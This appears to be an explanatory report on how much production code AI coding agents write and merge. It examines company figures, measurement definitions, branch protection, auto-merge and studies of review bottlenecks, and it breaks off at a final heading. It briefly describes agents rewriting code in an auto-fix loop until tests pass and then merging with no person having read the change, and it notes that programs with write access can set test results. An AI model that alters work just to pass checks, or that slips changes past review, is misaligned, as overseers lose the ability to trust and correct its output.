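# How Much Production Software AI Coding Agents Write and Merge

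## How a code change reaches production, and what "written by AI" can mean

AI coding agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out software tasks described in ordinary language. They edit a project's files, run commands and tests, and submit the result to a shared codebase. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says such systems can do multi-step development work with limited or no human intervention. Older autocomplete tools only suggest how to continue the code a person is typing.

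Several companies now publish figures for how much code AI writes. Google's figure is 75% of new code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% of merged lines. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, says that agents start more than 40% of the pull requests (proposals to change a codebase) on its platform. These percentages count different things at different stages of a change, and none measures how much code reached users without a person looking at it. This section first follows one change all the way through.

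### From task to running system

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores its files and the history of every edit. The team combines its work in a main branch, the version it uses to build the product. New work usually starts on a side branch so that unfinished edits don't break anything for others.

When a payment form rejects valid postcodes, a developer finds the faulty function, edits it, and runs the application to test the fix. A coding agent can do all of this from a one-sentence request. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for the desktop version of its agent Claude Code, the agent reads the project's files, makes edits, starts a local server, clicks through the running page, and checks the logs for errors.

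A developer's settings determine how often a person steps in during editing. The desktop version of Claude Code offers five permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent stops before each edit or command, and the developer accepts or rejects it. Accept edits lets the agent change files freely but still requires permission for most terminal commands. In Plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes an approach without changing the source code. Auto mode runs everything, with automated safety checks in the background. Bypass permissions removes nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines. "An agent wrote it" can therefore describe both code that a developer approved edit by edit and code that an agent produced from a single prompt with no one supervising.

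The developer or the agent then records the edits as a commit, a labelled entry in the repository's history. Each commit names an author and sometimes lists the agent as a co-author. If the agent works under the developer's name and adds no co-author line, the commit looks like the developer's own work.

The next step is the pull request, which proposes adding one or more commits to the main branch and gives colleagues a place to discuss them. Its listed author doesn't always show who wrote the code. When Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, opens a pull request, the listed author is Copilot's bot account. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced in June that automatically generated release notes, which used to credit only that account, now name the developer who asked for the work, "with" Copilot. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes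 to a pull request* (2026) explains that since March 2026 Copilot can push its edits directly to a person's existing pull request, where it previously opened a second one on top. Claude Code on the desktop uses GitHub's command-line tool, logged in on the developer's machine, so GitHub can list a person as the author of a pull request in which the agent wrote every line.

Each new proposal normally triggers continuous integration, in which servers automatically build the software and run its tests. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so these jobs wait until someone clicks a button to approve them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. The wait slows the agent down, and since March 2026 administrators who accept the risk have been able to turn off the approval requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding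 agent Actions workflows*, 2026). When a test fails, a developer would ordinarily read the error and try again. Claude Code has an auto-fix setting that does the same in a loop.

Traditionally, a colleague then reviews the change, leaves comments, and either approves it or asks for more work. AI does some of this too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Such reviews were only advisory until 1 September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI approval can count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, administrators can limit it to particular files, and new commits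 cancel the approval as they would a person's. The announcement does not mention whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot wrote.

An approval is also weaker evidence than it seems that the reviewer read the change. In GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, Cassidy Williams, who runs developer advocacy there, jokes about the 1,000-line pull request that gets an "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as the reviewer's eyes glaze over. A developer can also read a change closely and leave no comment.

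Merging puts the change into the main branch. A person with write access to the repository clicks a button to merge it, or the platform merges it automatically, under rules that the next part describes.

After a change is merged, it still has to be deployed, or copied to production, the systems that users depend on. On some teams, a person releases a batch of merged changes on a schedule. On others, according to Williams, every push triggers tests, builds and security scans, and "if it passes, it deploys"; she writes that manual deployments are becoming rare. On these teams, whoever merges a change also deploys it. Many teams limit the effect of this with feature flags, switches that keep new code turned off in production until someone turns it on. If the postcode fix makes things worse, the team can turn off its flag or roll back to the previous version, which is easier when the change was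 small. Agents could in principle take over deployment too. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (2026), Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, engineers at Google, sketch a future system that would monitor signals from production, write the necessary changes, deploy them and involve developers for review where needed. They present this system as the last of three milestones and place the tools they measured at the first.

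### What holds a merge back, and what lets it through

Branch protection is the main control over which code changes reach production. An administrator sets rules for a branch, and the platform blocks any merge that does not meet them. The most common rules require a set number of approving reviews or a pass from the automated tests. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes many others. A team can require approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for the changed files. It can require that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest edits, which stops a contributor from adding unreviewed code to a proposal that colleagues have already approved. It can also require a successful deployment to a test environment before the merge.

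All of these are optional. Without a rule requiring tests to pass, collaborators can merge whenever they like. Even with such a rule, administrators are exempt by default, and a required test that the system skipped counts as satisfied. Any person or program with write access can also set a test's result, unless an administrator has specified which application may report it. This last exception probably mattered little when few programs had write access.

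GitHub adds a further safeguard for its own agent, Copilot. The developer who gave Copilot the task can approve the resulting pull request, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. That developer has a role close to an author's, and letting authors approve their own work would provide no check. The safeguard applies only where the repository requires approvals.

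A person with write access can turn on automatic merging for a pull request, and the platform then merges the change as soon as it has the required approvals and passes the required tests. GitHub turns the setting off if someone without write access pushes new edits, according to *Automatically merging a pull request*. Automatic merging doesn't change the requirements for a merge, so how much it delegates depends on what they are. If a colleague must approve the change, it saves someone from coming back later to press a button. But if passing tests are the only requirement, the change can enter the main branch before anyone has read it.

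Claude Code's desktop application has had an auto-merge option since February 2026, when Anthropic announced it in *Preview, review, and merge with Claude Code*. The option works only if the repository allows automatic merging. A developer can turn on auto-fix and auto-merge together, start another task, and come back to find the first one merged. The agent may have rewritten part of the code in the meantime to get the tests to pass, so the merged version may differ from the one the developer last saw.

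### Autocomplete and agents

Much of the confusion in the published percentages comes from counting two different kinds of tool together. One of them, autocomplete, works inside the editor while a person types, and the person decides on every suggestion. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reports that accepted suggestions at Google averaged 21 characters in 2022. Tabachnyk and colleagues report an average of 62 by March 2025, roughly a long line of code. Developers accepted 45% of suggestions in that later period. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) remarks that the author of code increasingly becomes its reviewer. That seems right, but with autocomplete the developer reviews a line at a time and still decides what to build and when it is finished.

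The prompted edit falls between autocomplete and agents. Google's version, Transform Code, lets a developer select code and type an instruction such as "add tests"; instructions average 37 characters. The tool proposes an edit, which the developer accepts or rejects. It does not run commands or open a pull request, so in terms of delegation it belongs with autocomplete.

An agent takes over deciding which files to open, which tests to run, and what to try after a failure. A person may never see the intermediate steps. Characters written by autocomplete and by an agent look identical in the finished file, and a company can count both as "AI-generated code" in the same total.

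### The measures in use

The share of characters is the natural measure for autocomplete, because the editor can log every keystroke. Write A for the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions, T for those they type and P for those they paste. Tabachnyk and colleagues define the fraction of code written by machine learning as

A / (A + T + P)

where P leaves out pastes of whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025 the result was 28.7%. With P dropped from the denominator, the same four weeks give 70.6%. The two results together imply that about 59% of the counted characters came from pasting and only about 12% from typing. Neither percentage is wrong, but a reader who sees one without the formula has no way to tell which it is. The 50% that Chandra and Tabachnyk reported in 2024 excluded pasted text, so the later figure to set beside it is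 70.6%. Someone who compared it with 28.7% would conclude that Google's use of AI had fallen by almost half.

The formula also counts characters when a developer accepts them, so a suggestion the developer deletes a minute later still adds to A.

The share of lines is usually measured later in the path, at the commit or the merge, so it leaves out text that nobody kept. It gives great weight to large changes, even repetitive ones. A migration, in which a team replaces an old component throughout its codebase, can alter thousands of lines in much the same way, while fixing a difficult bug may take only one. The share also depends on which lines and teams are counted. Anthropic's figure of above 80% covers lines merged to production, whereas its leaders' looser estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*,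 an earlier analysis by an AI safety organisation, put the share of merged lines at around 90% on a minority of Anthropic's teams and nearer 50% across the company.

The share of commits written by AI depends on how often developers and agents commit. One developer may commit every ten minutes and another once a day, and agents vary in the same way depending on their instructions. Squash merging removes this difference by combining all the commits in a pull request into one when it is merged.

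The share of pull requests credited to agents depends on whether one counts those opened or those merged, because agents can open them with little effort and the team can reject them. Siddiq and colleagues cite a comparison across 157 open-source projects in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of the pull requests from Claude Code and 91.0% of those from people. At those rates, agents that opened half of all pull requests would account for about 48% of the merged ones. The difference would be larger in projects that reject more of the agents' pull requests.

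Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* describes a count, available to customers, of pull requests created with and without Claude Code's assistance. This count shows how widely a team uses the tool, but not how much of each pull request the tool wrote.

### Ten changes, 10,000 lines

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A team merges ten changes in a week, totalling 10,000 lines. Agents wrote a 7,000-line migration and three changes of 500 lines each. People wrote the other six changes, at 250 lines each, with half the text in each coming from autocomplete.

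Agents wrote four of the ten changes, or 40%, and 8,500 of the 10,000 lines, or 85%. Autocomplete supplied the equivalent of another 750 lines, which brings AI's share of the lines to 92.5%. All ten changes had some help from AI.

The agents' share of the lines depends heavily on the migration. If the team had postponed it until the following week, agents would have written three of nine changes and exactly half of the lines. Counting commits changes the share again. If the agent had recorded the migration as eleven commits and every other change had taken one, agents would have made 14 of the 20 commits, or 70%. Squash merging would bring that back to four out of ten. If agents had also opened two more pull requests that the team rejected, they would have opened six of the twelve pull requests.

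A second person reviewed the migration and all six human changes. The only people who read two of the small agent changes were the developers who had asked for them. The remaining small agent change merged automatically after its tests passed.

| What one counts | Share of changes | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote it | 40% | 85% |
| Agents or autocomplete wrote at least part of it (changes), or wrote the text (lines) | 100% | 92.5% |
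| No human read it | 10% | 5% |
| No independent person read it | 30% | 15% |

"Independent" here means somebody other than the author or the invoking developer. The 85% that agents wrote is almost no guide to the 5% that no one read. A second person also read 85% of the lines, but a different 85%, made up of the migration and the human changes. Counting lines instead of changes makes AI's part in the writing look larger and the gap in review look smaller, because an agent wrote the one enormous change, the migration, and a colleague checked it.

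The denominator matters as much for review as for authorship. Of the agents' own four changes, one (25%) had no human reader and three (75%) had no independent human reader. A headline could truthfully give the share without independent review as 15%, 30% or 75%, depending on the denominator.

The example also includes information that an outside researcher would not have. If the two developers who invoked an agent read the code in their editors and left no comment, the repository's history shows three agent changes without a recorded human review. A researcher could not tell from that history which two had been read.

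We also can't tell from the ten changes who can deploy them. Merging may send the code straight to users, or an engineer may release it weekly and be ready to roll it back. Writing, approving, merging and deploying are separate steps, and a team can automate any one of them without automating the others. For example, it can let agents write every line but not give them permission to merge, or it can write everything by hand and let a pipeline put the result into production with no further human decision.

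## The case that AI writes most new code at leading companies

AI systems now produce more than half of all new code at a handful of leading companies, and most of the change happened within two years. The companies' own statements support that claim, which is probably true of Google and very likely true of Anthropic. The companies are less clear about how they count AI-written code and what engineers do with it before they merge it.

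### Google

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted", according to Google's published remarks. A year later, on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put the share at nearly half. She listed AI coding among the lasting savings that would help offset the cost of new infrastructure, according to a summary of the call by VectorShift, a software company. In April 2026, Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn.

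If the three figures measure the same thing, the share of new code that AI generated rose from about a quarter to a half in one year, and then to three quarters in roughly six months.

Pichai backed the 75% with examples. He wrote that agents and engineers working together had finished a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, and that a team using Antigravity, Google's platform for agents, had taken a Mac application from idea to working prototype in a few days. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such speed claims "pretty impossible to fact-check". That is fair, since nobody outside Google knows how long the migration would otherwise have taken. Pichai also wrote that Google was only "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", so autocomplete and prompted edits may account for much of the 75%.

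There is better evidence that Google's engineers use these tools in their ordinary work. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 Google developers who adopted Transform Code, the prompted-edit tool, during 2024 with 18,000 who had not adopted it by December. After adjusting for role, region, seniority and type of code, they estimated that adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they would have without the tool. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was observational, and some developers may have adopted the tool just as they entered a busy stretch of coding. Still, two thirds of the developers in the study chose to use an AI tool before agents were common.

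*The Pulse #113*, an issue of the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, appeared after Google gave its first figure and focused more on the phrase "reviewed and accepted by engineers" than on the 25%. It read the phrase to mean that Google still wanted a person to look at AI's code, even though the company already had heavy automated testing and could release a change to a few users at a time. That is plausible, because Google's normal process requires code review before any change enters the shared codebase, and Pichai may have been describing that process. But he may have meant only that a developer took the suggestion into the file, often with a single keystroke, which is how Google's engineering papers use "accepts". Pichai hasn't explained which kind of acceptance he meant, or why "reviewed and accepted" became "approved" in 2026.

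### Anthropic

Anthropic makes the most far-reaching claim and gives more detail to support it. It says Claude's share of its merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before the February 2025 preview of Claude Code to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include lines from files that other programs generated, which were not typed by people either.

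Engineers also merged more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. One employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

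Anthropic also describes work that is hard to dismiss as padding. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged success, so this result deserves less weight than the first.

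The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in late October 2026, before its initial public offering. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic states there that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, and that average daily code per engineer in the three months to 30 September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that both figures were still in the filing after Anthropic amended it in November.

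The multiple rose from eight to 45 in one quarter. Anthropic's engineers may have merged more than five times as much code between July and September as in the previous three months. Part of the jump could also come from a change in the measure, because the earlier figure describes the "typical" engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents could raise greatly.

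The two prospectus figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand. At 45 times that rate, the engineer now merges 4,500. If Claude wrote 90% of those, that leaves 450 lines a day from other sources, more than four times what the engineer produced before Claude Code existed. People who have mostly stopped writing code are not typing 450 lines a day. Either other programs generated much of the remainder, or Claude's share is well above 90% (it would have to be about 98% for the remainder to fall to 100 lines), or the two figures count different things. Under either of the first two explanations, people write less than 10% of the code.

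AI can write a high share of code without replacing any human work. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who still writes as much code as in 2024, and also merges seven times that amount from Claude, has an AI share of 87.5%.

### Other companies

By May 2026, many companies had announced a percentage for how much of their code AI writes. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists about a dozen of these figures, from 20–30% at Microsoft to "90%-plus" at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave its figure on a podcast. The list does not include OpenAI. Thubron cautions that the figures are not always comparable, since some describe new code, some describe shipped code, and some describe any work in which AI helped.

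| Company and speaker | Date | Figure | What it counts | Human review mentioned | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Pichai | October 2024 | More than 25% | New code, unit not stated | "Reviewed and accepted by engineers" | None published |
| Google, Ashkenazi | October 2025 | Nearly half | Code, unit not stated | Yes | None published |
| Google, Pichai | April 2026 | 75% | New code, unit not stated | "Approved by engineers" | None published |
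| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | October 2025 | About 90% | Code in the company's projects | Yes | Redwood Research estimated nearer 50% of merged lines |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Yes, engineers direct and review | None published |
| Anthropic, Rao | By May 2026 | "90%-plus" | "Its code" | Not reported | None published |
| Anthropic, prospectus | September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions", not defined | Yes, engineers direct and review | None; Anthropic discloses this about several of its metrics |
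| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects | Not reported | None published |
| Meta, internal target | For 2026 | 65% of engineers | Engineers who use AI for over 75% of the code they commit | Not reported | Not applicable to a target |
| Snap | April 2026 | More than 65% | New code | Not reported | None published |
| Airbnb, Brian Chesky | By May 2026 | 60% | Code, unit not stated | Not reported | None published |
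| DoorDash, Tony Xu | By May 2026 | "Well north of half" | Code, unit not stated | Not reported | None published |
| Chime | By May 2026 | 84%, from 29% four months earlier | Shipped code that AI helped with | Not reported | None published |

Microsoft's figure of 20–30% looks low next to the others, and it is also the oldest of them. Nadella, the chief executive, was describing code in the company's repositories that was "written by software". If he meant all the code there, including code from before AI tools existed, 20–30% would be an enormous share. A company whose codebase grows by 10% a year and whose AI writes every new line would reach only about 9% after the first year. He more likely meant recent code, but his wording allows both readings. "Written by software" could even include the output of conventional programs that generate code from templates.

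Meta's target counts engineers. Semafor wrote that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's 75%, but Meta could meet its target with AI involved in a much smaller share of its code. If all engineers commit the same amount of code, 65% of them use AI for just over three quarters of theirs, and the rest don't use AI, it has had a part in about 49% of the total. "Using AI for" code may also mean only asking it for a few suggestions.

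### How definitions change the number

Google's own figures are the clearest example of how AI's reported share of code depends on the measure. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI-based completion supplied 50% of code characters, not counting pasted text. In October, Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. He must have been using a different measure, since AI use at Google surely did not halve over that summer.

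Google's early headline figures may well have been the share of characters written by AI with pastes counted, though Google has never confirmed this. Tabachnyk and colleagues reported 28.7% on that measure for March 2025, and Pichai spoke of 30% on an earnings call the next month. On that measure, the rise to 75% in April 2026 is steep. Compared with the 70.6% that the same study gives without pastes, 75% would be only a small increase.

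It is also unclear whether Google could have kept using that formula, because an agent that edits files by itself has no keystrokes to compare with. Whoever calculated the 75% had to decide how to count the agent's work, and Google has not published that decision.

Reporters also interpret the same figure differently. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* interpreted Pichai's 30% as more than 30% of employees accepting AI's suggestions. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* reported it both as 30% of all code being written with AI's help and as nearly one in three code changes. These quantities could be very different. If a third of changes each contain one accepted suggestion, AI may have written only a few percent of the characters.

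Anthropic's figures for Claude's role are lower when they more closely measure who is in charge of the work. According to the company's September 2026 report on AI progress, described in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work and "led" 26% of research and development. The 90% is close to the share of code given in the prospectus. The 26% is a better guide to how much Anthropic has delegated, although Claude may not have decided to start the work it led.

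*When AI builds itself* gives two baselines for Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in output per engineer, first 2021–2025 and later 2024. Output per engineer was already rising in 2025, so the 2021–2025 baseline should be higher and the multiple somewhat lower.

Some reports change the meaning of Anthropic's claim. An investors' note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), states that Anthropic "merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude". Anthropic had claimed that Claude wrote that code, without specifying who merged it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* took its headline figure from the leaders' estimate, which includes scripts and experiments, and gave the measured 80% only in the body of the article.

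### What a share prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Once the statement takes effect, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the statement contained an untrue material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care to check the statement.

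Investors who lose money because of a false statement in a blog post, podcast or earnings call have a harder case than those misled by a prospectus. They usually have to sue under the general rule against securities fraud and show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Lawyers preparing a prospectus therefore have good reason to ask for the records behind each number and remove any number the records can't support, so it is unlikely that Anthropic invented its 90% figure.

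Infobae reports that the 90% figure comes from Anthropic's internal records, and that no third party has independently verified the several operating metrics the company calculates from its internal systems. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice on its cover that the SEC has not passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy, and that the information is incomplete and may change.

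Anthropic also leaves "contribution" undefined. As Infobae points out, it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and the prospectus gives no figure for how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person altering it first. The missing definition weakens the legal protection against a false figure, since a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a share of something unspecified was false. The filing is good evidence that Claude accounts for more than 90% of some internal count. *When AI builds itself* carries less legal risk but has a more useful number, because Anthropic explains what it counted.

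### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that Claude wrote about 90% of the code in Anthropic's projects. He added that his forecast had come true at Anthropic and several other companies, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Anthropic заявила, что ИИ пишет 90% кода, но инженеры по-прежнему нужны*.

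Whether his forecast was right at his own company depends on which code counts. He may have been about right by the leaders' looser count, but his forecast was too early for merged code. Redwood Research's estimate from around the deadline was nearer 50% across the company, roughly halfway between the low single digits of early 2025 and the 90% he had forecast. Anthropic reported more than 80% for May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Its first documented figure above 90% is for September 2026, a year after the deadline, and that figure applies to merged code only if "contributions" means something close to merged lines.

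At other leading companies the forecast was wrong. Google's share of AI-written code was nearly half in October 2025 and only 75% the following April. Chime's 84%, the next highest figure after Anthropic's in Thubron's list, includes any shipped code that AI helped with. The best support for Amodei's claim about "several other companies" comes from start-ups. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that a quarter of the founders in a new intake produced up to 95% of their code with AI. Those projects are small and have no old code to maintain, which makes them among the most favourable settings for AI coding.

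Across the industry, the forecast failed by a wide margin. Companies that announce a percentage are presumably pleased with it, yet more than half a year after the deadline, the property company Compass reported only 30–40% and the streaming service Fubo about 35%. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted a slower rise, to 95% within five years. That deadline has not yet passed, and Anthropic's experience makes his prediction look less far-fetched than it once did.

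### Companies that sell the tools

Google and Anthropic sell AI that writes code, so both benefit when people believe AI writes most of their own code. McKenna (2024), reporting Pichai's first figure for the business magazine *Fortune*, already mentioned the charge that technology companies were "blowing AI smoke" on earnings calls to justify their spending. The blog Rentier Digital describes *When AI builds itself* as both a warning and a product catalogue. PitchBook treats the 80% figure as validation of Claude Code, which it says brings in $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Anthropic's incentive also goes beyond selling subscriptions. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have each version of Claude help build the next, and the code figures are evidence that the plan is working.

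This is a good reason to distrust the choice of measure. A company with several defensible percentages will tend to publicise a high one, and its executives will round up. Amodei claimed at Dreamforce that teams were becoming ten times as effective. Five months later, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought even this was probably too high.

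Other companies may not be able to match Anthropic's use of Claude, because Anthropic's engineers use it without paying the retail price. Business Standard reports that since April 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. A customer that used Claude as heavily relative to its payroll would spend more on Claude than on wages.

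But companies that don't sell coding tools report similar shares, which the objection doesn't explain. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, both claim that AI writes more than half of their code. Such companies also have incentives to exaggerate, since investors like to hear about AI and a high percentage can help justify job cuts. Semafor notes that Snap cut its planned hiring as soon as it reached 65%. These incentives may inflate the figures, but they are unlikely to turn a true share of 10% into a reported 60% at many different companies.

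Engineers' own choices are harder to explain as marketing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* cites a report that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, have permission to use Claude Code, which competes directly with Google's own tools. Google gains no publicity from this, so the most likely reason is that the engineers wanted Claude Code for their work.

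Both companies have also published information that weakens their case. Anthropic wrote that its eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review has become a bottleneck. When AI's share of Google's code was about 30%, Pichai estimated the gain in engineering speed at 10%, 9to5Google reported.

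## The case that the percentages overstate what AI contributes

Sceptics point to gaps like the one between AI's 30% share of Google's code and Pichai's figure of a 10% gain in speed. Even if AI writes most of the code at a few companies, they argue, code is now so easy to produce that its volume is a poor guide to how much work gets done. They also doubt that companies such as Anthropic are typical. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the companies' announcements as evidence of "adoption rather than effect". Two large studies let us compare the volume of code with the amount of software people finish.

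### Lines of code as a measure of work

Counting lines was a poor way to measure programming long before AI. A developer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the program but gets credit for only 50 added lines. Someone who copies one function into ten files gets credit for ten functions, and has to fix all ten if the original has a bug.

These faults mattered less when every line took effort to type. An agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, so developers now ask for code they would never have written by hand, such as a script they will run once or a second version of a design for comparison. Some of this extra code is useful, but it is probably worth less per line, because people used to save their effort for the code they needed most.

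Agents may also write more lines than a person would for the same job. Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for tracking engineering teams, cites its own earlier finding that pull requests written with AI's help contained 18% more code on average. If all of that difference is padding, and a person and an AI each do half the work, the AI writes 118 lines for every 100 the person writes, so its share is 54% instead of 50%. That much padding couldn't raise the share to 90%, which would require the AI to write nine times as many lines as the person.

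The choice of tasks could distort the figures more. Jellyfish also found that the pull requests developers made with an agent were 12% smaller than their others, and the median one changed one file instead of three. It concludes that teams deliberately pick narrow, well-defined tasks for agents, such as small bugs in a user interface. An agent could open ten pull requests for ten such bugs while a person spends a week on one difficult change. Counting pull requests would make the agent's contribution look ten times as large as the person's.

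All these counts become less reliable when managers turn them into targets. Shopify has made reflexive use of AI "a baseline expectation" for its staff, according to *Vibe Coding*. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. An engineer there can raise that count by splitting one change into two pull requests.

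Even at Google, people disagree about how far engineers have adopted AI. In April 2026, the month Pichai announced the 75% figure, Steve Yegge, a programmer and writer who once worked there, passed on an informant's account that cast doubt on the company's adoption. Google disputed it. Both accounts are testimony rather than measurements. The informant may know only one part of a large company, and Google has a commercial reason to defend its reputation. Both could be right if Google's engineers use AI constantly but seldom hand whole tasks to agents.

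### More code, but no clear rise in finished features

The best evidence about ordinary software companies comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard. They analysed Jellyfish's records of more than 700 companies and 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). The records cover 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests. They also include tickets from systems such as Jira, where teams list planned work and mark off finished items, so Chen and Stratton could count completed features as well as code.

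The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing each company's activity before and after it adopted the tools, and it distinguished autocomplete assistants from agents. Comparing a company with itself removes lasting differences between companies, such as size or line of business. It is less effective at removing the effects of other changes that happened when agents arrived, such as a reorganisation. Since 95% of the companies had adopted agents by March 2026, few remained to show what would have happened without them.

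After companies adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests, but the rate at which they completed feature tickets did not change significantly. UA.News' *Study* reports the same result for individual issues and for the larger features that teams call epics. Chen and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks. The tickets show no sign that AI freed engineers for more creative and complex work, a hope Chen and Stratton described in an earlier post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*

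Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is an increase of 700%, compared with an increase of 30% across these hundreds of companies. The dates don't match exactly, and a company can adopt agents while many of its engineers barely use them, but the gap is still a strong reason not to treat Anthropic as typical.

Chen and Stratton's explanation is that human review became the bottleneck. The average time between opening a pull request and merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of employees who review code grew by 14%, while total employment did not change significantly.

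With 23% more pull requests, each open for 49% longer, a company would have about 83% more of them open at any one time. But a longer wait alone can't explain why the number of completed features did not increase. If every feature arrives three and a half days late, the company still finishes as many per month once the initial delay has passed. Engineers may spend so much time reviewing that they do less of their own work, or each feature may need more pull requests because the first attempt was wrong. The growth in reviewing staff and in rejected changes makes both likely. Some of the extra pull requests may also contain work that no ticket records.

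The rise in comments is weaker evidence that people are overloaded. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI review, and AI wrote about 23% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI wrote none before agents arrived, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

Press accounts also put AI's part in pull requests at 10.8%, but they don't make clear what the figure counts. Infobae writes that agents "participated" in 10.8% of pull requests, while UA.News writes that agents were "responsible for" that share, which could mean that they opened them. The figure more likely counts pull requests that agents reviewed, because both accounts put it next to AI's share of review comments and conclude that people still do most of this work. Since the wording doesn't settle this, it would be a mistake to compare the 10.8% with GitHub's figure of more than 40%,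 which counts pull requests that agents start.

The finding about features has been more consistent between versions than the explanation for it. Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also reported no significant increase in features shipped. But code quality seemed steady then, and Jellyfish saw pull requests moving through its customers' systems faster. The slower merges and more frequent corrections appear only in the later version, which has more companies and more data on agents.

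Other companies that monitor software teams have found similar gaps. *Vibe Coding* reports that Faros AI's panel of 22,000 developers showed lasting individual gains by May 2026, but review time had grown several times faster. In CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build and test workflows, the number of workflows teams ran rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Workflow runs are an even weaker measure of work than lines, since an agent may rerun the tests after every edit. The median team's fall is more informative, though a minority of teams could still have merged far more.

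### From lines to releases

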